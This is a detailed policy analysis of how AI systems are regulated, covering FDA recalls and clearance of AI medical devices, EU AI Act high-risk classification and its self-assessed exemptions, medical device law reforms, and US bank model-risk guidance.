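*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. These devices accounted for 182 recall events, with each pairing of a recall number and a device counted as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. About 43% of the events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

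That last figure describes the timing of recalls, and most devices were never recalled. The researchers estimated that 96.6% of devices went through their first year without a recall. A recalled product can also stay in use if its maker is able to correct a software fault with an update.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which the researchers suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Large companies may also have more units in use and better systems for finding faults, either of which would lead to more recalls even if their products were no worse. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

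A later analysis makes the link with validation look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
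| Documents unclear | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The raw difference in recall risk between devices with and without a clinical study is large. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that devices with unclear documents had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Combining software with hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall, with 4.45 times the risk of software alone.

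The products in the Harrison.ai petition were software, so these studies do not show that such tools are recalled often. But a low recall rate is weak evidence that the tools work well. The American College of Radiology said that radiologists who disagree with an AI result rarely stop to report it to the FDA's database of device problems. If the radiologist and the software miss the same tumour, which is more dangerous, nobody may notice.

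### Whether clearance is worth defending

One reading of this evidence is that clearance is too thin to justify the months a company spends in review. The FDA lets many products through without a clinical study, and almost none has been shown to benefit patients. The history of mammography software supports this view. The *National Center for Health Research's NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices (2026)* notes that older detection tools, though authorised by the FDA, spread widely before anyone had shown that they helped. A large later analysis found that they did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the overall rate of cancer detection.

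However, the people who documented these gaps mostly want stronger review. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. For much the same reason, the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, opposed broad exemptions for tools that influence the diagnosis of serious disease.

The other reading is that the 510(k) is the only point at which an outsider examines the tests, and that it catches real problems. The main evidence is the FDA's record of holds, though Harrison.ai cites the same record as a sign that the agency's expectations are wrong. The record fits both explanations. The reviews protected patients if companies responded to the holds by fixing their software or withdrawing claims they could not support, but mostly caused delay if companies only supplied more data about software that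 already worked.

The FDA could help settle this by publishing what changed between submission and clearance. Harrison.ai complains that the agency does not systematically track when companies remove findings or narrow a product's uses in response to FDA feedback. The company sees those reductions as a hidden drawback of review, but companies may have made some of them because tests showed that a feature did not work.

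On present evidence, the FDA was right to refuse the petition. Its holds concerned the quality of companies' tests, and the petition would have let companies sell devices without an outside check of those tests. The public would also have lost the summaries that the FDA publishes with each clearance. The American College of Radiology calls these summaries the main public source on how a device performs, and researchers needed them to discover how limited the evidence was.

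The case for an exemption would be stronger if someone independent could see how the products performed in use. The college proposed requiring exempt manufacturers to join a national registry, like the one it already runs, that compares each site's results with those elsewhere. A few years of such data could show whether companies with a good record on one product do well on the next, an assumption for which the FDA found no evidence.

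## The EU AI Act: providers who classify their own systems as not high-risk

The FDA refused to let Harrison.ai and its competitors launch new radiology products on their own judgement. The EU AI Act gives more freedom to companies that make software for hiring, lending or exam scoring. The provider (the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name) decides whether the system is high-risk. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk avoids nearly all the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

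### What is on the list

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. In employment, for example, the list includes software that filters job applications but not software that books meeting rooms.

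As in US device law, a provider largely sets a system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would make disclaimers less useful to companies than they have been in the United States. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider could not exclude high-risk uses just by ruling them out in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promoted them.

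Taken literally, this would make a chatbot sold for every kind of office work a high-risk system, because employers could ask it to rank applicants. Its provider could avoid that by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials. The classification would still depend on the provider's own claims about the chatbot's intended use, as long as they were consistent. If an employer adapted the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 of the Act could make the employer the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

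Annex III omits some systems that affect people just as much as those it lists. It includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness but excepts software that detects financial fraud, because financial firms are expected under EU law to look for fraud. However, an honest applicant whom a fraud model wrongly flags can lose a loan just as an applicant with a low credit score can. The provider of the fraud model does not need the Article 6(3) exemption, so it does not have to write an assessment or register the system. The European Commission also considers lending to companies to be off the list, even when the lender checks the finances of an owner who backs the loan.

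### The four conditions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence decisions. A provider passes this test by meeting at least one of four conditions, and according to the European Commission, there is no separate assessment of risk. A provider therefore can't exempt a scoring tool by arguing that it is harmless because it is very accurate, and a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

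The table gives examples from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them useful or less useful |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision, or linking its conclusions to the evidence | Proposing a substantially different decision |
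| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines that bear on a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Some of its distinctions will still be hard to apply. For example, it accepts software that flags errors in a finished decision, but says that an improvement should not alter the legal or economic position of the person affected. An official who corrects a flagged error in a benefits decision may well change how much money the claimant receives. The two positions are consistent only if the change is attributed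 to the official, not the software, and that attribution is hard to defend when the official accepts every flag instead of investigating it.

Search tools are similarly hard to classify. The Act's preamble gives searching as an example of a preparatory task, yet the Commission rejects the procedural exemption for software that labels documents as more or less useful. A search tool that ranks its results does nearly the same thing.

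The condition on past decisions gives software the most influence. A school could use software to find that a teacher's latest marks are out of line with earlier ones, and the marks could change as a result. The teacher must have finished marking before the software makes the comparison, and the software may not propose new marks. Someone must also review the discrepancy properly, which the Commission takes to mean re-examining everything the teacher considered along with the software's output. Experiments on human review suggest that this review will work only if schools give reviewers enough time.

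Elsewhere the Commission gives human review little weight. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by requiring a person to make the final decision. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The US exclusion for decision support software, by contrast, depends on a doctor's ability to check the recommendation. The Commission does have to consider whether people can override a system when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III, so human control can help keep a type of system off the list.

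### The profiling override

A system that meets one of the conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without making any judgement or prediction about them.

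Profiling keeps a system high-risk even when the people profiled are not the ones the decision is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. That use could qualify for the exemption, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so the system remains high-risk.

The profiling override is probably the most important limit on Article 6(3). Most of the uses in Annex III are listed because they involve judging people, and software that judges people from their personal data is almost always profiling them. Without the override, a provider could try to claim the exemption for a system that scores job candidates by describing the score as preparation for an interview.

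### What the provider has to write down

The provider of an exempt system must register it under Article 49(2) and document its assessment under Article 6(4), but nobody has to approve the document. The Commission expects the assessment to explain the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people.

The four conditions concern what a system is for, not how well it works. A tool that turns CVs into a uniform table could drop foreign qualifications it does not recognise, and a recruiter who read only the table would not see them and might turn down a suitable applicant. The provider could still describe the task as procedural and claim the exemption without measuring how often this happens.

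### Sorting applications, then scoring candidates

Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts incoming job applications by vacancy. The next version also scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on how well they suit the job.

| Step | Files applications by vacancy | Also scores candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, if it infers the vacancy from the text. A simple rule that reads a job number may fall outside the Act | Yes, if it infers the score from the application |
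| Is the use in Annex III? | Probably, because it handles applications for recruitment | Yes, because it evaluates candidates |
| Does it meet a condition? | Yes, a narrow procedural task, and also preparation if it comes before the assessment | No, because a score is a judgement that feeds into the decision |
| Does it profile people? | No, because it evaluates nothing about them | Yes, because it predicts how well a person would do the job |
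| Classification | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Paperwork before sale | Written assessment and registration | Full high-risk duties, a declaration of conformity and registration |
| Who checks the result before sale? | The provider | The provider |

The European Commission gives software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for as an example of a system that could qualify as not high-risk. It also considers that software could qualify if it flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them.

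A feature between these two versions is harder to classify. If the tool marked applicants who had not given the number of a legally required licence, it would arguably only be checking that the form was complete, whereas marking applicants whose experience seemed irrelevant would be evaluating them. Only the second feature would clearly make the tool high-risk, even though recruiters might treat both marks the same way and never open the applications.

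The company could not avoid the rules by selling the sorter and the scorer as separate modules meant to work together. The European Commission would treat them as one system if their joint output materially influenced decisions about individuals, and the sorter would lose the exemption it could have had alone. The Commission would apply the same principle to AI agents that carry out linked steps. A separable sorter that did not feed the scores could remain exempt.

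The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* says the exemption offers employers "limited relief" and is most likely to benefit purely logistical tools. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* warns that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. The European Commission's overview of the Act also lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. That presumably refers to sorting by merit, but a company cannot tell which rules apply from the name "CV sorter" alone.

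### Who checks a high-risk system

The provider of the scoring tool has far more to do than the provider of the sorter. It must manage risks throughout the tool's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. It must also test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

The provider then checks its own compliance under Article 43's internal control procedure. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking. Legislators reasoned that notified bodies, the outside organizations that assess conformity, had experience in product safety but that these systems posed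 different risks, so they limited their role at least for an initial period.

A company that classifies its hiring tool as not high-risk avoids the duties to test the tool and to keep records that an authority could inspect later. It does not avoid outside review, because the tool would not have faced any in either category. Its customers avoid duties too, such as the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some organisations must make before they use an Annex III system. A rejected applicant loses the Act's right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision. Since outsiders examine neither kind of system before sale, they depend on what they can find out afterwards, and they can find out much less about an exempt one.

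Providers of biometric systems depend most on how quickly harmonised standards appear, because they need them to avoid assessment by a notified body. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If most standards were still missing when the rules started to apply, and the Commission had not adopted common specifications in their place, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body. The provider of a candidate-scoring tool could still assess itself, even without a standard.

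Under internal control, the provider also assesses later changes to its system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work similarly, except that the FDA reviews them. For most Annex III systems, only the provider reviews the plan before sale.

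### The dispute over registration

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to drop registration for exempt systems would still have required providers to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request. The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk. That reasoning depends on providers having classified their systems correctly, and a register is one of the few ways outsiders can check this.

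The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion in January 2026. They argued that it would make providers much less accountable and tempt them to claim the exemption wrongly. An authority can request a document about a system only if it knows the system exists.

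Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the form. The shorter form saves providers some work but gives less information to customers and researchers, who will therefore rely more on authorities to request the full assessment.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the register has a secure section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Secrecy may be justified for some police tools, but it prevents asylum seekers and suspects, who cannot choose another provider, from looking up how the provider classified the system.

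The register could also help the Commission decide whether to change the exemption itself. The Commission may add or modify conditions in Article 6(3) if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Such evidence would be very hard to gather without a record of which systems had relied on which condition.

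### Doubtful cases and the missing final guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed the deadline and published its draft on 19 May. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that the delay helped speed up the Omnibus's passage, and that more than 110 EU businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing.

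The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned, and the final guidelines still appeared to be outstanding in early December 2026. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, says the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* (2026) says there was no formal timeline beyond a plan to finish before the rules apply. Related guidance is also unfinished. On 24 November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission had begun consulting on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments, with comments open until 15 January 2027.

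A provider that cannot tell whether its system is high-risk can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority, but the draft guidelines do not require it to ask, or tell it to wait for an answer before selling the system. The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The instruction to read the conditions narrowly suggests that a doubtful system should count as high-risk, but the provider makes that decision and saves money by deciding that the system is not high-risk.

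The guidelines will still matter, because national authorities are likely to start from them, and a provider that departs from them will need to explain why. The draft settles some questions, including whether having a human decision-maker or a line in the terms of service is enough to avoid the rules. It is less helpful for software that selects or arranges information without explicitly evaluating anyone. These are also the cases in which a provider can most plausibly claim the exemption.

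### Enforcement after a wrong classification

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can investigate under Article 80 if they have sufficient reason to think a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. It can fine a provider that fails to comply in time or that misclassified the system to get around the rules. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

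These powers are considerable, but a provider that makes an honest mistake has little risk of a fine if it corrects the mistake in time. A provider with a plausible written argument may therefore conclude that the worst likely outcome is having to comply later. Complying later has costs, since the provider may have to reconstruct records about its training data, repeat its testing and explain the change to customers. Still, a provider that is unsure has a financial reason to try the exemption first.

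Authorities also need to find misclassified systems. They can use the register to choose systems to check, and the European Commission encourages organisations that buy a system to look up its entry. But a buyer may be reluctant to challenge a classification that also spares it work. Self-reported compliance is also a concern under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify what the providers of these models declare.

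### How many systems could fall in or out

No one yet knows how many providers will use Article 6(3), because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. Estimates for the whole high-risk category vary widely. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but could not decide about the other 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. In another appliedAI survey, of 113 AI start-ups, a third expected their own systems to be high-risk.

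Neither group was a representative sample, and appliedAI did the work before legislators agreed the final text of Article 6(3), which should move some of the unclear cases out of the high-risk category. The Commission's examples should settle others. But even if a much smaller share were unclear, the status of many systems would still depend on how their providers read the rules.

New York City also lets companies decide whether a similar rule applies to them. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, but each employer decides whether its software does so. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers that consider their software out of scope do not have to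 report that decision. The EU register should reduce this uncertainty for providers that rely on Article 6(3), but it will not show which providers decided that their systems fall outside Annex III, because they do not have to register.

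## The EU AI Act: exclusion by sector and by date

Annex III covers uses such as hiring and lending, so most makers of medical software, lifts or factory robots do not need the Article 6(3) exemption. Instead, Article 6(1), which relies on EU product law, determines whether the AI in their products is high-risk. Whether the Act's main duties apply to such a product depends on its risk class, its sector and the date it first went on sale.

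### AI in products that need an outside assessor

An AI system must meet two conditions to be high-risk under Article 6(1). It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. If the maker may assess the product alone, the AI in it is not high-risk under this rule, however much harm a mistake could do.

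This spares companies from having two competing risk classifications for one product. But it also means that a change in product law can alter the reach of the AI Act, which matters most for medical software.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. A notified body must assess devices in class IIa and above, while makers assess most class I devices themselves. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that this leaves virtually no medical software in class I. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are automatically high-risk under the AI Act.

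A program that grades eczema from photographs and suggests a treatment is in class IIa today. If legislators lowered its class, it would no longer need a notified body's review, and so would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act.

| | Class IIa | Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the program before sale | A notified body | The maker |
| Is it high-risk under Article 6(1)? | Yes | No |
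| AI Act duties on training data, testing and human oversight | Apply from August 2028 | Do not apply |
| Device law's own safety and clinical requirements | Apply | Apply |

The provider of a candidate-scoring tool also assesses its own product but must meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The maker of a class I eczema program would have neither an outside assessor nor those requirements. Some class I software could still be high-risk under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

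### Features that are not safety components

The Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the high-risk category by adding three paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a) of the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, AI is not a safety component if it serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1c) removes the high-risk classification under Article 6(1) from AI in products that need an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as their use of radio spectrum.

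Suppose a hospital ventilator has two AI features. One adjusts the oxygen supply, and the other dims the screen when staff are unlikely to be looking at it. The oxygen control is plainly a safety component. The dimmer probably isn't, unless it could hide an alarm, in which case Article 6(1b) would apply. Quality control is likely to be more disputed. AI that checks whether an X-ray image is sharp enough does not make a diagnosis, but if it accepts a blurred image, a doctor may miss a tumour.

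Taylor Wessing welcomes the change as a way to take purely ancillary features out of the high-risk category. The change does not remove software that is itself a medical device, such as the eczema program, because Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself the product as well as AI that is a safety component.

Unlike a provider that relies on Article 6(3), a company that decides its feature is not a safety component does not have to document its reasons or register the system. The outside assessment that the product as a whole still needs reduces this concern, because the assessor can question what the company says about the feature.

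### Two lists of product law

Section A of Annex I lists laws on toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices and several other kinds of product. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. Section B lists laws on cars, trains, farm vehicles, ships' equipment, drones and aviation security.

AI in Section B products can still be classified as high-risk, but under Article 2(2) only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and a few of the Act's closing articles apply to it. The provider of a braking system that uses AI therefore has no duty under the Act to check its training data for bias or to design for human oversight. Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the transport laws. Those articles set no deadline for writing the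 rules, and the Commission can take the requirements into account and still adopt weaker ones.

Section B products still undergo some pre-market review. For example, national authorities must approve new types of car before they can be sold. The exclusion removes duties specific to AI and leaves the rest to regulators who know the sector. Whether this weakens oversight depends on how well those regulators handle problems such as unrepresentative training data, which older safety laws were not written to address.

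### Why machinery moved and medical devices stayed

In its November 2025 Omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for medical devices but keeping the devices in Section A. Committee amendments in Parliament would have gone further, deleting Section A and moving medical devices to Section B, according to Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*. Underwood (2026) reported on the vote in March in *MEPs Vote To Delay And Simplify AI Act Rules For Medical Devices*.

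The Council, which represents the member states, wanted medical devices to stay under both sets of rules. It got this in the deal the two institutions reached on 7 May 2026, which left medical devices in Section A and moved machinery to Section B. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the trade association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe is not a neutral source, since it had wanted the same treatment for its members. But if its account is right, bargaining influenced the outcome more than any comparison of how dangerous the products are.

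Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), machinery makers need to comply only with the safety rules for their sector, which must ensure an equivalent level of health and safety. The EU's new machinery law will still require a notified body, an outside assessor, to check machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

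Makers of medical devices got a smaller concession. Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements for products in Section A if the product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must specify these limits by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules start to apply to such products. The power covers the technical requirements and most duties of providers, but not the duties of organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to prepare for both regimes until the Commission adopts the limits.

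### The proposal to rewrite the device rules

The Omnibus did not settle the matter, because the Commission had already proposed a different answer on 16 December 2025, in a separate bill to simplify the MDR and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) gives the expected savings as €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs.

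The bill would move both device laws to Section B. The Commission would then have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting detailed rules for devices. Until it adopted such rules, no specific duties would replace those that device makers had lost. Notified bodies that assess AI devices would have to meet some of the Act's standards for assessors.

The bill would also rewrite Rule 11, which would then generally put medical software in class I, with higher classes for more serious situations. This could matter as much as the move to Section B, because software that dropped to class I under the new rule would leave the high-risk category and no longer need a notified body's review, even if legislators kept medical devices in Section A.

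It is not yet clear how much software would drop to a lower class. Gleiss Lutz points out that the draft could put a program in class IIa merely because doctors use it in "non-serious situations", which make up much of medicine. On that reading, there would be even less class I software than now. The eczema program could end up in class I or class IIa, depending on the final wording.

Other changes would make outside assessment lighter for devices that still need it. Certificates from notified bodies, which now last at most five years, could be valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews in proportion to risk. In some cases, a maker could prove a device's safety without clinical data. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) explains that the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment because the key features of the existing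 law would not change. That may be true of the device rules as a whole, but it is hard to argue for AI devices, which would leave the AI Act's high-risk regime almost entirely.

### What the device industry and its critics want

MedTech Europe wants AI requirements for medical technology to come through the device laws alone. It argues that these laws are already rigorous, and that applying the AI Act as well "does not raise the bar" but adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new products. The complaint about paperwork is partly justified, since manufacturers must satisfy two laws while many of the standards for one of them are missing. However, Article 8 of the AI Act already lets them put the documentation for both into a single file.

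The claim that the Act adds no protection beyond device law is weaker. *Medical AI at Risk* argues that device law examines safety and performance but does not fully address biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results across groups of patients. The AI Act has explicit requirements on these. A device can perform well on average but poorly for one group, and an assessor is more likely to notice this if the law requires the maker to check for it.

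The paper's best argument is that moving devices to Section B would remove duties on hospitals that the Commission's rules for manufacturers would not obviously replace. Device law mostly regulates manufacturers, while the AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and make sure that staff can oversee them. These duties address a real source of error, since experiments on human review found that much of the harm from wrong advice depends on how people respond to it.

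The academics argued against Parliament's amendments in March 2026, but most of their case also applies to the Commission's device proposal, which would move the same products to the same section. Their argument that the AI Act would supply immediately needed safeguards is now weaker, because the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. They are right that the alternative, future rules with no guaranteed date or content, could take even longer.

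The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned in December 2026 that fewer independent assessments and exceptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. It has a commercial interest in these assessments because its members are paid to do them. Its *Medizinprodukte* suggests lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lower requirements for everyone. The FDA rejected a similar appeal to past performance from Harrison.ai, but the German proposal would reduce the checks without ending them.

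### Where the proposal stands

The member states have been more open to a single set of rules for AI medical devices than their stance on the Omnibus suggested. The Council's progress report of 5 June 2026, a month after the Omnibus deal, said that several delegations supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, and that some of them wanted the Commission to have stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. Several were also cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026) had welcomed the proposal in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

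Parliament's public health committee approved its version of the MDR and IVDR revisions on 3 December. That version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband complained the same day about exceptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the move to Section B. The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December, which the TÜV-Verband also criticised for lowering safety requirements for AI.

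Reports differ on when the full Parliament will vote. The Council's June report gave early 2027 as Parliament's target. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report of 25 November, announced a vote in December, but this may be the committee's vote. The committee cannot commit the full Parliament, so a plenary vote in early 2027 is still possible. Parliament and the Council will then have to agree on a common text, and until they do, medical devices remain in Section A and Rule 11 stands.

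### What the new dates exclude

The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

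The Omnibus's 16-month delay to the Annex III rules also lets systems launched in that period stay outside them indefinitely. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in use when they start only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launched a CV-scoring tool in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the original timetable, but now it may never have to unless it significantly changes the design.

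Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. The Act's protections will therefore eventually cover people whose benefit claims are handled by an old system, but may not cover people who apply to a private employer that uses one.

Legislators had a reason to exclude existing systems, since a company may no longer have the records it would need to document how it chose its training data years ago, and forcing it to comply could mean withdrawing a tool that works. But the exclusion also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, because improving one may trigger the full set of duties. Most companies will want to update their AI eventually, which should limit how long the exclusion lasts.

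There may be disagreement about which updates count as a significant change, because the Act does not define the term. Its preamble says the term means much the same as "substantial modification", which depends partly on whether the provider planned for the change in its first conformity assessment. That criterion is little help with a system that went on sale before the Act required such an assessment.

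### One program from 2027 to 2029

Suppose the company behind the eczema program sells it only to private clinics, and the device laws stay as they are.

| Date | Event | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The program goes on sale after a notified body has assessed it under the MDR | Not yet in force |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start for AI in regulated products | Do not apply, because the program was already on sale |
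| October 2028 | The company repairs a security flaw | Still do not apply, because the design is essentially the same |
| February 2029 | The company replaces the model and adds psoriasis | Apply in full, because the design has changed significantly |

If the company had first sold the program on 3 August 2028, it would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements before the sale. If it had designed the program for public authorities, it would have to comply by August 2030 even without the new model. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is not obvious whether a state-run hospital is one.

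The outcome in February 2029 also depends on the device bill. If legislators had put the program in class I by then, Article 6(1) would no longer cover it, and the company could add psoriasis without any high-risk duties. If they had left it in class IIa but moved medical devices to Section B, a notified body would still assess the program, but under device law and any AI requirements the Commission had added to that law.

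### Defence, research and open-source software

Article 2 also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever the product or date. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force therefore cannot rely on this exclusion for its sale to the police.

The Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A research model loses its exclusion when doctors start using it to treat patients, because research is then no longer its only purpose.

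The Act exempts AI released under a free and open-source licence unless it is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. A developer who releases a CV-scoring system as open source therefore has the same high-risk duties as a company that sells one.

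## Bank models: guidance that leaves generative AI out

US law has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring. Banks check their own models, and for 15 years the same guidance described how they should do so. In April 2026 bank regulators replaced it with a shorter text that leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.

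Leaving generative AI out of the guidance means a bank that uses it has no description from regulators of the checks it should do itself, and examiners have no common standard to compare its work with. The exclusion doesn't let the bank avoid an outside pre-market review, because none was required before.

### What regulators asked of banks from 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the older guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

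The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be opinions, such as a loan officer's rating of a company's managers, as long as the output was a number. Credit scores, fraud scores and loss forecasts clearly met this definition.

The agencies expected banks to validate each model by checking whether its design made sense, monitoring whether it still worked as products and customers changed, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Banks were also supposed to review every model at least once a year.

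The guidance was based on the principle of effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve described in its covering letter as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentive if their bonus rises with the number of loans approved, and has no influence if the lending department can ignore their reports.

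Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models, with details such as each model's purpose, limits and last validation date. An examiner could use that list to pick the models that mattered most. The agencies also told banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff set aside a model's result, because frequent overrides could mean the model needed rebuilding.

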